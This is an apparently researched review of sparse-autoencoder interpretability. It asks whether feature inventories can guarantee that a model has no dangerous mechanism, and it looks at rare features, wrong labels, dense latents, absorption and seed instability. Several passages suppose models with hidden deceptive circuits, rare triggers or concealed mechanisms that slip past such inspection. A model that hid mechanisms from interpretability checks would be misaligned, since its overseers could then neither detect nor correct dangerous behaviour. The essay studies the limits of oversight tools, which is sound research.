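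The open suites are also still too narrow to support a claim of completeness. Their widest dictionaries have about a million latents, and those in *Qwen-Scope* have at most 128,000. If the rule from Claude 3 Sonnet carried over to Qwen models, which nobody has shown, a concept would need to occur about once in every 128,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, to have an even chance of getting its own latent.

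Research on image models suggests that frequency matters outside language too. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) matched latents with concepts that people had marked in photographs, and found that match quality depended partly on how common the concept was. For one rare concept, birds with purple underparts, none of the four images retrieved showed the attribute. The study also found that enlarging even an untrained dictionary can raise its matching score, because there are more latents to choose from. Templeton and colleagues required a label to single out the concept, which makes chance matches less likely in their work, but the result is still a reason for caution about any count that grows with width.

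Some of what dictionaries miss is due to their design, and a better design might find it without being wider. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) tested several designs on artificial data built from about 9,000 known features, so the researchers could check how many each design recovered. In one setting, three designs explained between 63% and 65% of the variance but scored 0.55, 0.61 and 0.78 on a measure of recovery for which 1 is perfect. A fourth, called MP-SAE, explained 95% and scored 0.98. But 9,000 features is far fewer than a billion, and nobody has a list of a real language model's features to check against.

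Anthropic's interpretability team has also shifted its main focus from a long-term effort to understand models' mechanisms fully towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, as Lindsey (2026) explained in December in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team now looks less likely to build the billion-latent dictionary it estimated was needed.

### Why a small error does not exclude a rare feature

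A dictionary can have a low reconstruction error and still be missing something important. The usual measure of error is an average over tokens, so leaving out a rare feature barely raises it.

Let *V* be the average squared distance between the model's activity and its mean. Suppose the dictionary entirely misses a feature that is active on a fraction *p* of tokens, where it adds a vector of squared length *a*², and suppose this vector is unrelated to the rest of the error. The fraction of variance unexplained then rises by

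$$\Delta = \frac{p\,a^2}{V} = p\,s$$

where *s* is the feature's squared length as a share of the variance on a typical token. For a feature active on one token in a million, *p* is 0.000001. Even if the feature were as large as all the activity on a typical token, so that *s* equalled 1, missing it would add only a millionth to the unexplained variance. If about 50 features share the activity equally, *s* is 1/50 and the increase is one part in 50 million.

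Dividing the total unexplained variance by this amount gives the number of such features that could be missing:

| Variance explained | Missing features that would fit in the error |
|---|---|
| 65% | 17.5 million |
| 99% | 500,000 |
| 99.9% | 50,000 |
| 99.9999% | 50 |

The first row is the minimum that Templeton and colleagues report for their three dictionaries. A dictionary would have to explain more than 99.999998% of the variance to rule out even one missing feature of this kind by the size of the error alone. The table gives upper limits, and most of the error may well come from something other than missing features. Still, no published reconstruction figure comes close to ruling out a rare feature.

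Measuring the effect on the model's predictions does not solve the problem, because this too is normally an average. Suppose the feature is active on one token in a million, and losing it makes the correct next token 22,000 times less likely there. This adds about 10 to the loss on that token, measured in natural-logarithm units, but only 0.00001 to the average loss. The model's behaviour on those tokens could therefore change completely without any visible change in the score.

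Published errors are much larger than this. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reports that replacing GPT-4's activity with the output of a dictionary of 16 million latents reduced its performance to that of a model trained with about 10% of the compute. The third premise is therefore well supported in its claim about the remainder's size, but less so in its claim that the remainder is unexamined, since researchers have started to study both unlabelled latents and the error.

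### Wrong labels

A feature can also escape notice when the dictionary contains a latent for it but the label is wrong. A person searching the inventory for dangerous features will then pass over the latent just as if it were missing. A wrong label may be worse than no label in one respect, because the searcher can at least see that an unlabelled latent needs investigating.

Templeton and colleagues studied a latent that could easily have been mislabeled. It was active on a misspelled variable name in a short Python program, so a quick label might have been "typos". Further tests showed that it was inactive on typos in English prose but active on division by zero and invalid inputs, in several programming languages. When the researchers forced it to be strongly active on correct code, Sonnet made up an error message. They concluded that it represents a wide range of errors in code, though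 they had not shown that it covers every kind.

That label took several rounds of testing by hand, which is impractical for millions of latents. If only 1% of the 12 million live latents in the largest dictionary had seriously misleading labels, that would be 120,000 latents. The actual share could be much higher, since many random labels pass automated tests when the pass mark is low.

A latent may also be inactive on some passages that fit its label, even when the label correctly describes the passages where it is active. In the July 2024 notes, Anthropic researchers asked Claude to pick out text about particular concepts from 160,000 snippets, then checked how often the corresponding latents were active. The labels did not describe the latents perfectly, and several latents together seemed to represent each broad topic. The researchers could not tell whether this fully explained the gaps.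 A latent labelled "deception" could therefore be inactive during some cases of deception, and its presence in the inventory could give false reassurance about safety.

### What limits the contents of the remainder

The fourth premise is the most open to dispute. It is too strong as stated, because a model's behaviour partly limits what its remainder can hold. If an undescribed mechanism often caused obvious harm, users and testers would notice. The remainder could still hold a mechanism that is rarely active, or one whose effects nobody checks.

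Rare features might still matter for safety. Olah described them as less important because they are uncommon, which is true of their effect on average performance. But enumerative safety concerns the worst case, in which a mechanism active once in a billion tokens might matter more than any other, and a widely used model can produce that many tokens quickly.

Researchers who think that unlabelled latents mostly carry structural signals also reject this premise. Their evidence could make a dangerous remainder much less probable, but it would still allow exceptions, which a universal claim rules out. To restore the guarantee, they would need a reason why the remainder could not contain a dangerous mechanism, and a survey that found 99% of unlabelled latents harmless would not provide one.

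### Which claims the argument defeats

The labelling claim fails whether or not the unlabelled latents are dangerous, because every large dictionary tested so far has many latents without a passing label. The coverage claim is very probably false of existing dictionaries. The missing London boroughs are good evidence against it for Claude 3 Sonnet, although some boroughs may be present as combinations of latents.

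The argument shows that when a large remainder is unexplained, the inventory alone cannot justify certainty that the model has no dangerous mechanism. Enumerative safety was supposed to provide that certainty, so the argument defeats the guarantee simply because nothing has ruled out danger in the remainder. The model may still have no dangerous mechanism, so the argument does not show that the mechanism claim is false.

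### Running only the part that people understand

One could avoid the argument by no longer making claims about the original model. In the comments on *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, a post by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, a reader suggested that people who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part. Doing so would leave out any deceptive circuit in the other 0.1%. With a dictionary, this would mean replacing the model's activity with the decoder's output and discarding the error, perhaps along with every unlabelled latent.

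Running a model on its dictionary's reconstruction alone would remove any dangerous mechanism in the remainder, so no one would need to prove that there is none. At present, this greatly reduces performance. Bushnaq estimates in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that inserting a single leading dictionary usually cuts a model's performance to that of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Inserting dictionaries at many layers could make the loss worse. Another commenter on Nanda's post said that no explanation known to them accounted for more than about 20% to 50% of the small part of a model it was meant to explain.

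Nanda agreed that the idea might work under a stricter definition of understanding, but doubted that a dictionary's reconstruction would qualify. The exact strength of each latent can carry information that its label does not mention, and some latents may not mean quite what people think. Discarding the error would therefore not fix wrong labels. Nanda also worried about what might emerge from combining many parts that each make sense individually.

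### Whether the argument proves too much

Critics can reply that the same premises would defeat any safety claim based on experience, because some cases always remain unexamined and might reveal a fatal flaw. Engineers cannot test a bridge under every possible load, and doctors cannot try a drug on every patient.

The reply is correct about inductive claims, which infer from examined cases to unexamined ones. But enumeration was attractive because it was meant to do better than induction. Olah hoped that a complete list would cover even the inputs that testing misses. Anyone relying on an inventory with an unknown remainder still has to use induction to draw conclusions about the unexamined part from the examined part.

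Defenders of inventories can accept this and make a more modest claim. Amodei, for instance, hopes for a "brain scan" with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, which is some way short of a guarantee. How much such a scan would reassure people depends on how often it misses things. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous mechanism, and that the inventory would reveal such a mechanism 60% of the time, with no false alarms. If the inventory reveals nothing, the chance of danger falls to

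$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.40}{0.10 \times 0.40 + 0.90} \approx 4.3\%$$

If the inventory would reveal the mechanism 99% of the time, the chance falls to about 0.11%. The result therefore depends heavily on the detection rate, which the coverage studies do not measure. The 60% in this example is the share of London boroughs with a latent in one dictionary. There is no evidence that dangerous mechanisms are as easy to find as London boroughs. They could be easier to find if they rely on common features, or much harder if they are rare or if training has led the model to conceal them.

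## The case that unexplained latents carry routine structural signals

The argument against completeness claims assumes that the unexplained latents could represent anything. Some researchers have looked for limits on what they represent by studying dense latents, which are active on more than 10% of tokens. Dense latents are few but can account for much of the activity that lacks a good label. If they mostly track things like a token's position or part of speech, that activity is less worrying than you would expect from its volume.

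Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) make the fullest case for this view in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*. They worked mainly with the *Gemma Scope* dictionaries of about 16,000 latents for the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B. They argue that dense latents reflect something in the model and that many of them have identifiable functions.

### Removing the dense subspace and retraining

If the training procedure produced dense latents, they should appear whatever activity the dictionary learns from. To test this, Sun and colleagues trained a dictionary on layer 25, the last layer of Gemma 2 2B, and identified its dense latents. They then removed the subspace spanned by these latents, meaning all combinations of their directions, from the model's activity and trained a new dictionary on what remained. For comparison, they trained a third dictionary after removing the subspace spanned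 by an equal number of non-dense latents.

With the dense subspace removed, the new dictionary learned almost no dense latents, while the comparison dictionary still learned many. The result was the same for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents. The number of dense latents also levelled off within about the first 100,000 training steps, so longer training does not seem to remove them.

As expected, latents for the removed directions did not return. The absence of other dense latents in their place is more informative, because training would be expected to produce replacements if it simply tended to make some latents dense. However, the comparison matched the number of latents, not the amount of activity they carried. The dense subspace probably held much more of the variance, so a stricter control would remove an equal share of variance from elsewhere. The experiment also doesn't show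 that later computation uses the dense subspace, or that each dense latent matches one feature.

An earlier workshop paper by the same group, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, gives a reason to doubt that dense latents and structural signals match one to one. Dictionaries trained from different random initializations learned the same dense subspace but different dense latents within it. The subspace is therefore better evidence about the model than any single dense latent.

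### Why dense latents come in pairs

Most dense latents have a partner that reads and writes nearly the opposite direction. Sun and colleagues measured this with an antipodality score. If latent *i* reads direction **e**ᵢ and writes direction **d**ᵢ, its score is

$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i}\ \cos(\mathbf{e}_i, \mathbf{e}_j)\cdot\cos(\mathbf{d}_i, \mathbf{d}_j)$$

For example, if two latents have a cosine of −0.96 between the directions they read and −0.95 between the directions they write, the product is about 0.91. Two near-copies of one latent would also score highly, but the researchers found scores near 1 only where both cosines were near −1. Most dense latents scored above 0.9, particularly those active on more than 30% of tokens. Frequent latents also had high scores in GPT-2, in an earlier layer of Gemma 2 2B and in two dictionary designs.

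The pairs arise because a latent's activation cannot be negative. Suppose a quantity in the model takes the values −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 equally often. One latent can add its direction for the positive values, but the negative values require a second latent that points the opposite way. Each latent is active on 40% of tokens.

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, worked out when it is optimal for an idealised dictionary to split a single quantity between two latents. If the sparsity penalty is small, a quantity that stays at its minimum on more than half of tokens gets one latent, and any other quantity gets two. Two are always enough, even if a few values lie far from the rest. The optimal zero point is the median, so at most half of the values lie on either side of it. This would explain why dense latents are rarely active on more than 50% of tokens.

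Dorrell also notes that the pairs disappear when activations can be negative. *AbsTopK* (2025) presents a dictionary that allows negative activations. The dictionary keeps the activations with the largest absolute values, so one latent can represent two opposing concepts. It outperformed two standard designs in tests on four language models.

Two unlabelled dense latents may therefore represent only one unexplained quantity, split between them. The split may also make them harder to label, because people seldom have a word for "above the median of some quantity".

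### Six classes of dense latent

Sun and colleagues tested the dense latents in every layer against six descriptions. Most of the tests compare a latent with something researchers can measure directly, so they do not depend on a language model inferring a label from example passages.

| Class | What the latents follow or affect | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of a sentence, a paragraph or the whole text | Rank correlation stronger than 0.4, positive or negative |
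| Meaningful-word | Whether the token is a noun, proper noun, verb, adjective or adverb | AUC above 0.75 |
| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 tokens most promoted, or most suppressed, start with the same character |
| Nullspace | Directions that hardly affect next-token scores directly | More than 0.2 of the direction the latent reads lies in the ten weakest output directions |
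| Context-binding | The topic that is current in a particular text | More than 75% of the changes caused by steering go the predicted way |
| Principal-component | The direction in which the model's activity varies most | Cosine similarity above 0.75 |

To study position latents, the researchers ran 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens through the model and measured how far its activity pointed along each latent's direction. They compared this with the distance from the last full stop, the last line break and the start of the text. Latents that tracked position in sentences and paragraphs were prominent before layer 10, while latents that tracked position in the whole text occurred throughout the model. One paragraph latent did not respond to line breaks that the researchers had inserted, so it seems to follow real paragraph boundaries. Position is useful to represent on every token because, for instance,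 the length of a sentence so far helps predict whether a full stop comes next.

For the meaningful-word class, Sun and colleagues used about 200,000 tokens from the Brown Corpus, a collection of English texts with every word's part of speech marked. The broad group in the table predicted the latents' activity better than narrow categories such as verbs did. It reached an AUC of about 0.8 for many dense latents in early layers, compared with 0.5 for guessing. For a yes-or-no prediction like this one, the AUC is the average of the share of active tokens that are in the group and the share of inactive tokens that are not.

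Alphabet latents make the model more or less likely to write tokens that begin with a certain letter. The researchers found them by calculating how each latent's output direction changes the score of every possible next token. At layer 25, the final layer, 114 latents met the cutoff. Of these, 21 were dense, making up 20% of the layer's dense latents. One was active on 16% of tokens, and 98 of its top 100 tokens began with R. Others were narrower, such as a latent for tokens beginning with "Br" that was active on only 0.6% of tokens. Alphabet latents were dense only in this layer.

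The principal-component class describes a latent's geometry but doesn't explain much about its function. One pair of latents consistently reconstructs most of the direction in which the model's activity varies most, and changing the dictionary's width or sparsity doesn't remove this pair or add many more like it. But these latents generally have no clear interpretation and fit none of the other classes.

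### Latents that regulate confidence

The nullspace latents had seemed especially hard to explain. Their activity follows no obvious pattern in the text, and the tokens they promote are mostly odd fragments that rarely appeared in the model's training data. At layer 25, only 0.4% of all latents belong to this class, but three quarters of those are dense, and they make up 40% of the layer's dense latents.

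These latents involve directions that have little direct effect on the output of the unembedding matrix, which converts the model's final vector into next-token scores. Activity in these directions can still affect the scores through RMSNorm, which divides the vector by a measure of its overall size before the model computes them. Extra activity in these directions makes the vector larger, so the division shrinks its other components more. The scores then move closer together, and the model's prediction becomes less certain.

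Suppose the model is choosing between two tokens, and the part of the vector that affects the scores has length 3. With no activity in the ignored directions, the favoured token leads by 4 points and has a probability of 98%. Adding activity of length 4 in an ignored direction raises the vector's total length from 3 to 5, which reduces the lead to 4 × 3/5 = 2.4 points and the probability to 92%. The model's entropy, which measures how spread out its predictions are, rises from 0.09 to 0.29 (in natural-logarithm units).

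To find out whether Gemma uses this mechanism, Sun and colleagues held the activity along a latent's direction constant, which removed any information it carried, and measured the change in entropy. They tested the latents most closely aligned with the ignored directions, taking one from each pair, and compared them with 50 random latents. Some aligned latents changed entropy much more than the random ones did, and latent 14325 had a particularly large effect. Removing its pair's direction lowered entropy. When they repeated the test with the RMSNorm division fixed at its original value, the change was much smaller. The pair's activity also rose and fell with the model's entropy across the text.

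This is some of the best evidence in the taxonomy because it shows both what the direction does and how. It doesn't extend to every nullspace latent, though. Removing some of the others had a negligible effect on entropy, and the researchers speculate that these carry different signals. The alphabet and nullspace classes could together cover 60% of the dense latents at layer 25, but fewer have a demonstrated function.

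### Latents that hold the current topic

In the middle layers, some dense latents stay active over long stretches of text. When a language model labelled one of these, latent 7541 at layer 12, examples from a single text produced specific labels, such as the music of a particular rock band or the effects of trauma on children, while examples from several texts produced vague ones, such as "Lists or enumerations of related items or concepts".

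When the topic changed within a text, the active latent often switched to its opposite. In one document, latent 7541 was active on facts about a casino, and its opposite was active on the search for a buyer. In another, one was active on health care and the other on a press conference. Sun and colleagues suggest that such a pair may work as a register, a slot in which the model tracks the current topic.

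They tested this by steering. They gave Gemma a text of at least 400 tokens and recorded the passages on which each latent in a pair was active. Gemma then continued the text three times: once normally, once with activity pushed towards the first latent, and once with activity pushed towards the second. A judge model classified each continuation as closer to the first latent's passages, closer to the second's, or unclear. When steering changed the judgement, it usually did so in the expected direction, including in 81.5% of cases for one pair at layer 13.

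The researchers then varied which passages the judge saw. For 11 of the most successful pairs, the judge found 2% to 5% of cases unclear when the passages came from the same text, but 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. Steering therefore pushes the model towards a definite topic, but the topic varies between texts.

Sun and colleagues could not rule out the alternative explanation that these latents represent a single general property that people find hard to describe. They also note that labels based on one text tend to be too specific for any latent, so the labels alone are weak evidence for a register. The steering results are stronger evidence, although the researchers call a binding mechanism an unproven possibility.

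### Evidence from other models and dictionaries

The taxonomy covers a single model, with one dictionary width and sparsity setting per layer, but an Anthropic study of another model offers some support. In April 2025, Brian Chen and Josh Batson looked at the ten most frequently active latents in a dictionary of 30 million for a Claude Haiku model. They had plausible interpretations for six, including latents for content words, commas, newlines and places where a sentence could end. They had expected so large a dictionary to split any frequently active latent into rarer ones. Because it hadn't, they suspected that all ten had an interpretable role.

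Only the most active of the ten latents clearly resembled one that Sun's group had found in Gemma, and Chen and Batson found no antipodal pairs. Even the latents for likely and unlikely sentence endings were only slightly opposed, with a cosine of −0.14. The absence of pairs does not contradict the Gemma findings, because the Claude dictionary predicts MLP outputs rather than reconstructing the residual stream. The study supports the general idea that dense latents often concern grammar and layout, but it does not confirm the six classes.

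In *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not*, Deng, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested the origin of dense latents in another way. They trained dictionaries alongside a small component that could rebuild 24 dimensions of the activity with no sparsity requirement. On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, this reduced the number of dense latents by up to 84%, as one would expect if most dense latents exist to rebuild a small part of the activity that is present on nearly every token.

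The model also depends heavily on this part. Removing it multiplied next-token prediction loss by 7.5, whereas removing the 24 directions of greatest variance multiplied it by only 2.8. The two sets of directions are almost identical geometrically, so a small difference in direction can greatly change how much removal harms prediction. This is another reason not to treat the principal-component class as an explanation.

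### Training dense latents away

The usual sparsity penalty depends only on the average number of active latents, so it does not matter whether a few frequent latents or many rare ones make up that number. To suppress dense latents, Smith and colleagues added a term that rises with the square of each latent's frequency. If latent *i* is active on a fraction *p*ᵢ of tokens, the penalty takes the form

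$$\lambda \sum_i p_i\left(1 + \frac{p_i}{p_0}\right)$$

where *p*₀ is the frequency above which the new term outweighs the old one. The change came at a small cost in reconstruction.

The formula also shows why the change might conceal the problem, as Smith and colleagues feared. The usual penalty is 0.4λ both for one latent active on 40% of tokens and for 40 latents that are each active on a different 1%. With the change, if *p*₀ is 10%, the penalty is 2λ for the single latent and 0.44λ for the 40 latents together. Training therefore favours splitting a dense latent into rare ones, even if the pieces are no easier to understand.

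A reader made a similar objection in the comments on *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, the part of the post that describes the method. The reader suggested that dense latents might be the basic directions of a truly dense subspace, in which case splitting them would improve the dictionary's label scores but move it further from the model's own features. The researchers replied that this was quite plausible and that they had released the method as an idea for others to build on.

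According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, Google DeepMind used a frequency penalty for that suite too. The scarcity of dense latents in those dictionaries is therefore not evidence that Gemma 3 has fewer dense signals than Gemma 2. It also means that anyone repeating the taxonomy on the new suite would have few latents to classify. A smaller release, *a bunch of matryoshka saes*, may suit that purpose better. It covers two Gemma 2 models and one Gemma 3 model, with dictionary widths chosen to make the most frequent features easier to study.

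### The unexplained majority of dense latents

Sun and colleagues acknowledge explaining less than half of the dense latents they studied. Their cutoffs also let a latent count as explained when much of its activity is unexplained. A latent can pass with a rank correlation of 0.4 with position, which accounts for only about 16% of the variation in ranks. A meaningful-word latent can pass with an AUC of 0.8 even if a fifth of the tokens it activates on are not meaningful words and a fifth of the tokens it is inactive on are meaningful words. Some latents meet the cutoffs for two classes. The researchers describe the cutoffs as reasonable choices for illustration.

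Defenders can reply that a dictionary may mix several routine signals in one latent. Dense latents are often active together, so the dictionary gains little from giving each signal its own latent. A latent that mixed seven independent signals equally would have a correlation below 0.4 with each of them, so it would fail every test even if all seven were as harmless as position in a sentence. Different training runs share a dense subspace but not its individual latents, which fits this explanation well.

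But mixing could also hide an important signal. If a latent's correlation with position is only 0.4, another signal could account for most of the remaining variation, and the label "position" would draw attention away from it. A noisy mixture of sparse features could carry almost any content, and Sun and colleagues themselves suspect that some dense latents are such mixtures rather than representations of a single dense feature.

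The explained latents are probably more routine than the unexplained ones, so the pattern may not extend to them all. Researchers found the six classes with the tests they thought to write, and a test for sentence position is easier to write than one for an unfamiliar computation. Still, the nullspace latents show that a latent can look meaningless in context and yet have an ordinary function that appears when someone tests its effect on the output. It is therefore reasonable to expect more routine explanations, but not to assume that they will cover every dense latent.

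### Structural roles with variable content

Even a correct structural label can leave out what matters for safety. The label "holds the current topic" can accurately describe the role of a context-binding pair, but it doesn't identify the topic. The same pair could hold a casino sale in one conversation and a plan to deceive the user in another, and someone reading the inventory would see the same harmless label for both.

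Deng and colleagues also found evidence that the dense part of the activity carries content. They tested how accurately the topic of a question could be identified, using questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Removing their 24-dimensional component reduced accuracy from 98.7% to chance, while removing 2,048 latents associated with those topics from an ordinary dictionary made almost no difference. Searching for a few latents with the right topic labels could therefore miss much of what the model represents about a question's topic.

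A defender could reply that a topic register is a routine part of a model. A model needs one to write about cooking, and the register does not determine what the model does with the topic. In the published examples, the latents also followed topics that were obvious from the text, so an overseer could have identified the current topic by reading the document.

That reply works for topics that appear in the text. For enumerative safety, an inventory would also need to reveal topics that the model represented internally but had not mentioned, and nobody has shown whether context-binding latents ever hold such topics. If they do, the inventory would need to report what each of these latents holds in a given context, which a fixed label cannot do.

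The more clearly structural classes raise a milder version of the same problem, because a dangerous mechanism can use routine signals as inputs. For example, a model that behaved differently only after many pages of conversation would need to track its position in the text. The position latent would have the right label and an ordinary function, and the danger would come from how later layers used it. Ruling this out requires the mechanism claim, which is about how latents work together.

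### The rare latents

The taxonomy also covers only a small part of the dictionary. If 21 latents are 20% of the dense latents at layer 25, the layer has about 105 dense latents out of 16,384, or 0.6%. Explaining all 105 would not explain any of the others, including those that are both rare and unlabelled. In a dictionary of similar width for Gemma 2 9B, about 4,100 latents failed even the lowest pass mark discussed earlier.

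A dangerous mechanism might well involve these rare latents, because a latent for a trigger such as one small company's name would be active far too rarely to count as dense. Dense latents serve functions needed on a large share of tokens, which is a reason to expect them to be routine, but that reason does not apply to a latent active once in a million tokens.

Defenders have some evidence about less frequent latents. Of the 114 alphabet latents at layer 25, 93 were not dense, so at least one routine class extends beyond the dense latents. Smith and colleagues also found better label scores for rarer latents, which suggests that these are easier to explain on average. But neither finding is much evidence about the rare latents that remain unlabelled.

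Studying a random sample of the unlabelled latents would be more informative than further work on the dense ones. If researchers examined 300 of them and found only routine signals, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all the unlabelled latents carried anything else. In a dictionary with 4,100 unlabelled latents, that would still allow for around 40 exceptions.

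## The case that the remainder comes from the dictionary and not from the model

We can learn about a model from unlabelled latents only if those latents match something in the model. Some may be hard to describe just because of how the dictionary's training divided up the model's activity, as a gerrymandered electoral district can be hard to describe even if the people who live there are not unusual. If so, unlabelled latents are weaker evidence of hidden computation. But latents with good labels come from the same training, so the same doubt applies to the labelled part of an inventory.

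### Feature absorption

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) examined latents for the first letter of a word, which should be easy to label. In a *Gemma Scope* dictionary for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, latent 6510 was active on most tokens that start with S. It was inactive on "short", although the model can spell that word. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", was active instead.

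The researchers trained a simple classifier to find the direction that represents "starts with S". Latent 1085 was only slightly aligned with this direction (its cosine was 0.12, about a fifth of latent 6510's). But it was about five times as active on "short" as latent 6510 usually is on other words, so it added a similar amount of the first-letter signal.

To check that the model used this signal, the researchers prompted it for the word's first letter and switched off one latent at a time. Switching off latent 1085 had by far the largest effect. After they removed the "starts with S" component from that latent, switching it off no longer had a significant effect. The latent for "short" had absorbed the first-letter feature, which they call feature absorption.

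The sparsity penalty encourages absorption when one feature always occurs with another. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" by a direction **s** of length 1 and the word "short" by a perpendicular direction **t** of length 1. A clean dictionary has one latent for each. In an absorbing dictionary, the "starts with S" latent reads **s** − **t** and writes **s**, while the "short" latent reads **t** and writes **s** + **t**.

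| Token | Model's activity | Active in the clean dictionary | Active in the absorbing dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sun" | **s** | "starts with S" (penalty λ) | "starts with S" (penalty λ) |
| "short" | **s** + **t** | "starts with S" and "short" (penalty 2λ) | "short" only (penalty λ) |

The absorbing dictionary's "starts with S" latent gets a value of (**s** − **t**) · (**s** + **t**) = 1 − 1 = 0 on "short", so it stays inactive. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activity perfectly, but the absorbing one has a lower loss, however small λ is. Chanin and colleagues saw the same thing in a toy dictionary with four known features. The dictionary recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one feature occurred only alongside another.

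"A is for Absorption" reports absorption in every language-model dictionary tested, including hundreds of open-source ones, and more of it in wider and sparser dictionaries. It describes its measure as an underestimate because it counts only cases in which one latent clearly takes over and the main latent is completely inactive.

Absorption can make a latent hard to label, since no short phrase describes "starts with S, except for these particular words". It can also mislead someone using the dictionary without adding to the remainder. In the example, both latents would have reasonable labels and there would be no reconstruction error, but someone who used latent 6510 to find words starting with S would miss "short". This may partly explain why Anthropic researchers found latents that were inactive on passages matching their labels.

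### Dictionaries of different sizes

The units in an inventory also depend on the dictionary's width. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether latents form a unique and complete list of features that cannot be divided further. They added latents from wider GPT-2 dictionaries to narrower ones for the same layer. Some improved the reconstruction, so they carried information that the narrower dictionary lacked. Others made it worse because they duplicated information that the narrower dictionary already represented.

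The latents that helped are evidence that the dictionary's choice of units doesn't explain the whole remainder. Part of a narrow dictionary's error is information in the model that the dictionary missed.

Leask and colleagues then trained a second dictionary on the first dictionary's decoder directions. It split a latent for Einstein into parts for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. These parts resembled latents in narrower dictionaries, which suggests that wider dictionaries sometimes combine features as well as adding new ones.

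They give the example of a model that represents three colours and three shapes separately, and so has six features. A dictionary with six latents could match these features, and a blue square would then activate two latents. A dictionary with nine latents could instead have one for each combination, so that a blue square activates only one. The sparsity penalty favours the nine-latent dictionary, even though none of its latents is one of the model's six features.

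Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) offer evidence in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that dictionaries of different sizes have more in common than this suggests. They assume that each of a model's vectors is the sum of a few basic features from a fixed set. They prove that, under certain conditions, a small dictionary will learn the most common features, and larger ones will keep these and add rarer ones. They tested this on two embedding models, which turn a piece of text into a single vector. About 70% of the latents in 4,096-latent dictionaries had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 latents. Some broad features that disappeared in medium-sized dictionaries returned in larger ones, as the theory predicts.

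This makes it harder to dismiss latents as arbitrary. But 70% of 4,096 is about 2,900, or roughly 2% of the widest dictionary, and according to the theory these are the most common features. The result provides little evidence about the rare features that worry people who want a guarantee of safety.

### Different random seeds

If dictionaries found a model's own features, training one twice should produce much the same latents. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained dictionaries that differed only in the random seed for their starting weights. They matched the latents of two dictionaries to make the pairs as similar as possible, and counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its partner's. Two dictionaries of 131,000 latents for an MLP in Llama 3 8B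 shared only 30% of their latents. Two dictionaries of 32,000 latents for the much smaller Pythia 160M shared 42%.

Even with nine Pythia dictionaries, about 35% of a typical dictionary's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Latents found in one run but not another can still have good labels. One, for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, had a detection score of 0.87, but its closest match in another run was an unrelated latent that scored 0.56. Wider dictionaries shared a smaller proportion of their latents, which is a problem because widening a dictionary is the usual way to cover more features.

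Paulo and Belrose also learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every *Gemma Scope* dictionary started from the same seed. Similarities between those dictionaries are therefore weaker evidence about Gemma than they would be if the seeds differed.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) examines latents that do not recur across training runs. The researchers trained 96 dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2, each with a different seed. Most latents appeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. The unstable ones were more often about surface details, such as fragments of words, and had lower detection scores. Removing them had little effect on reconstruction or on the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones. These are average effects, so an unstable latent could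 still carry part of a rare mechanism.

As with dense latents, the unstable latents together covered a similar subspace from run to run, although the individual latents did not recur. A map can use either north and east or northeast and southeast as its axes and still give the position of every town. If training sets the axes this arbitrarily within part of the model's activity, some latents will lie along directions that match no single property of the text. A researcher could fail to label such a latent even if the model did nothing unusual there.

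Better training seems to fix some of the instability. *Aligned Training* (2026) attributes part of it to standard dictionaries learning their encoder and decoder independently, and presents a training method that makes dictionaries from different seeds more alike. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that more data helps too. In dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of latents closely matched those from a 500-million-token run after 5 million tokens of training, and 29% did after 50 million. Yet even with 5 million tokens, the dictionary's reconstruction was nearly as good, so ordinary scores can look good long before the latents stabilize.

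The overall score can also stay stable while the features a dictionary finds change. In *When can an interpretability claim be trusted?*, Tajfar and Tajfar (2026) trained small dictionaries on artificial data with known features. The average recovery score barely differed between three seeds, but 55% of the features counted as recovered with some seeds and not with others.

### Scores from partly random dictionaries

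In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (February 2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested whether good scores show that a dictionary has learned meaningful features. They trained dictionaries on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B while keeping some of the weights at or near their random starting values. In the mildest version, the direction each latent writes had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. The table gives their main comparisons.

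| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well labels predict activity | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| How well a single latent identifies a concept | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| How cleanly editing latents changes one fact | 0.72 | 0.73 |

In the last test, for example, a successful edit makes the model place Paris in Japan while still writing that people there speak French.

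The mildest restriction still allows a lot of learning, so these results are less damning than they may appear. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a component of 0.6 in a new direction, whereas two random directions in Gemma 2 2B, whose vectors have 2,304 numbers, typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. The stricter versions did worse. The dictionary explained 58% of the variance with its written directions completely fixed and 60% with its read directions fixed. In the second case, only about 30% of its latents had label scores above 0.7. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate dictionaries, not as a verdict on dictionaries in general.

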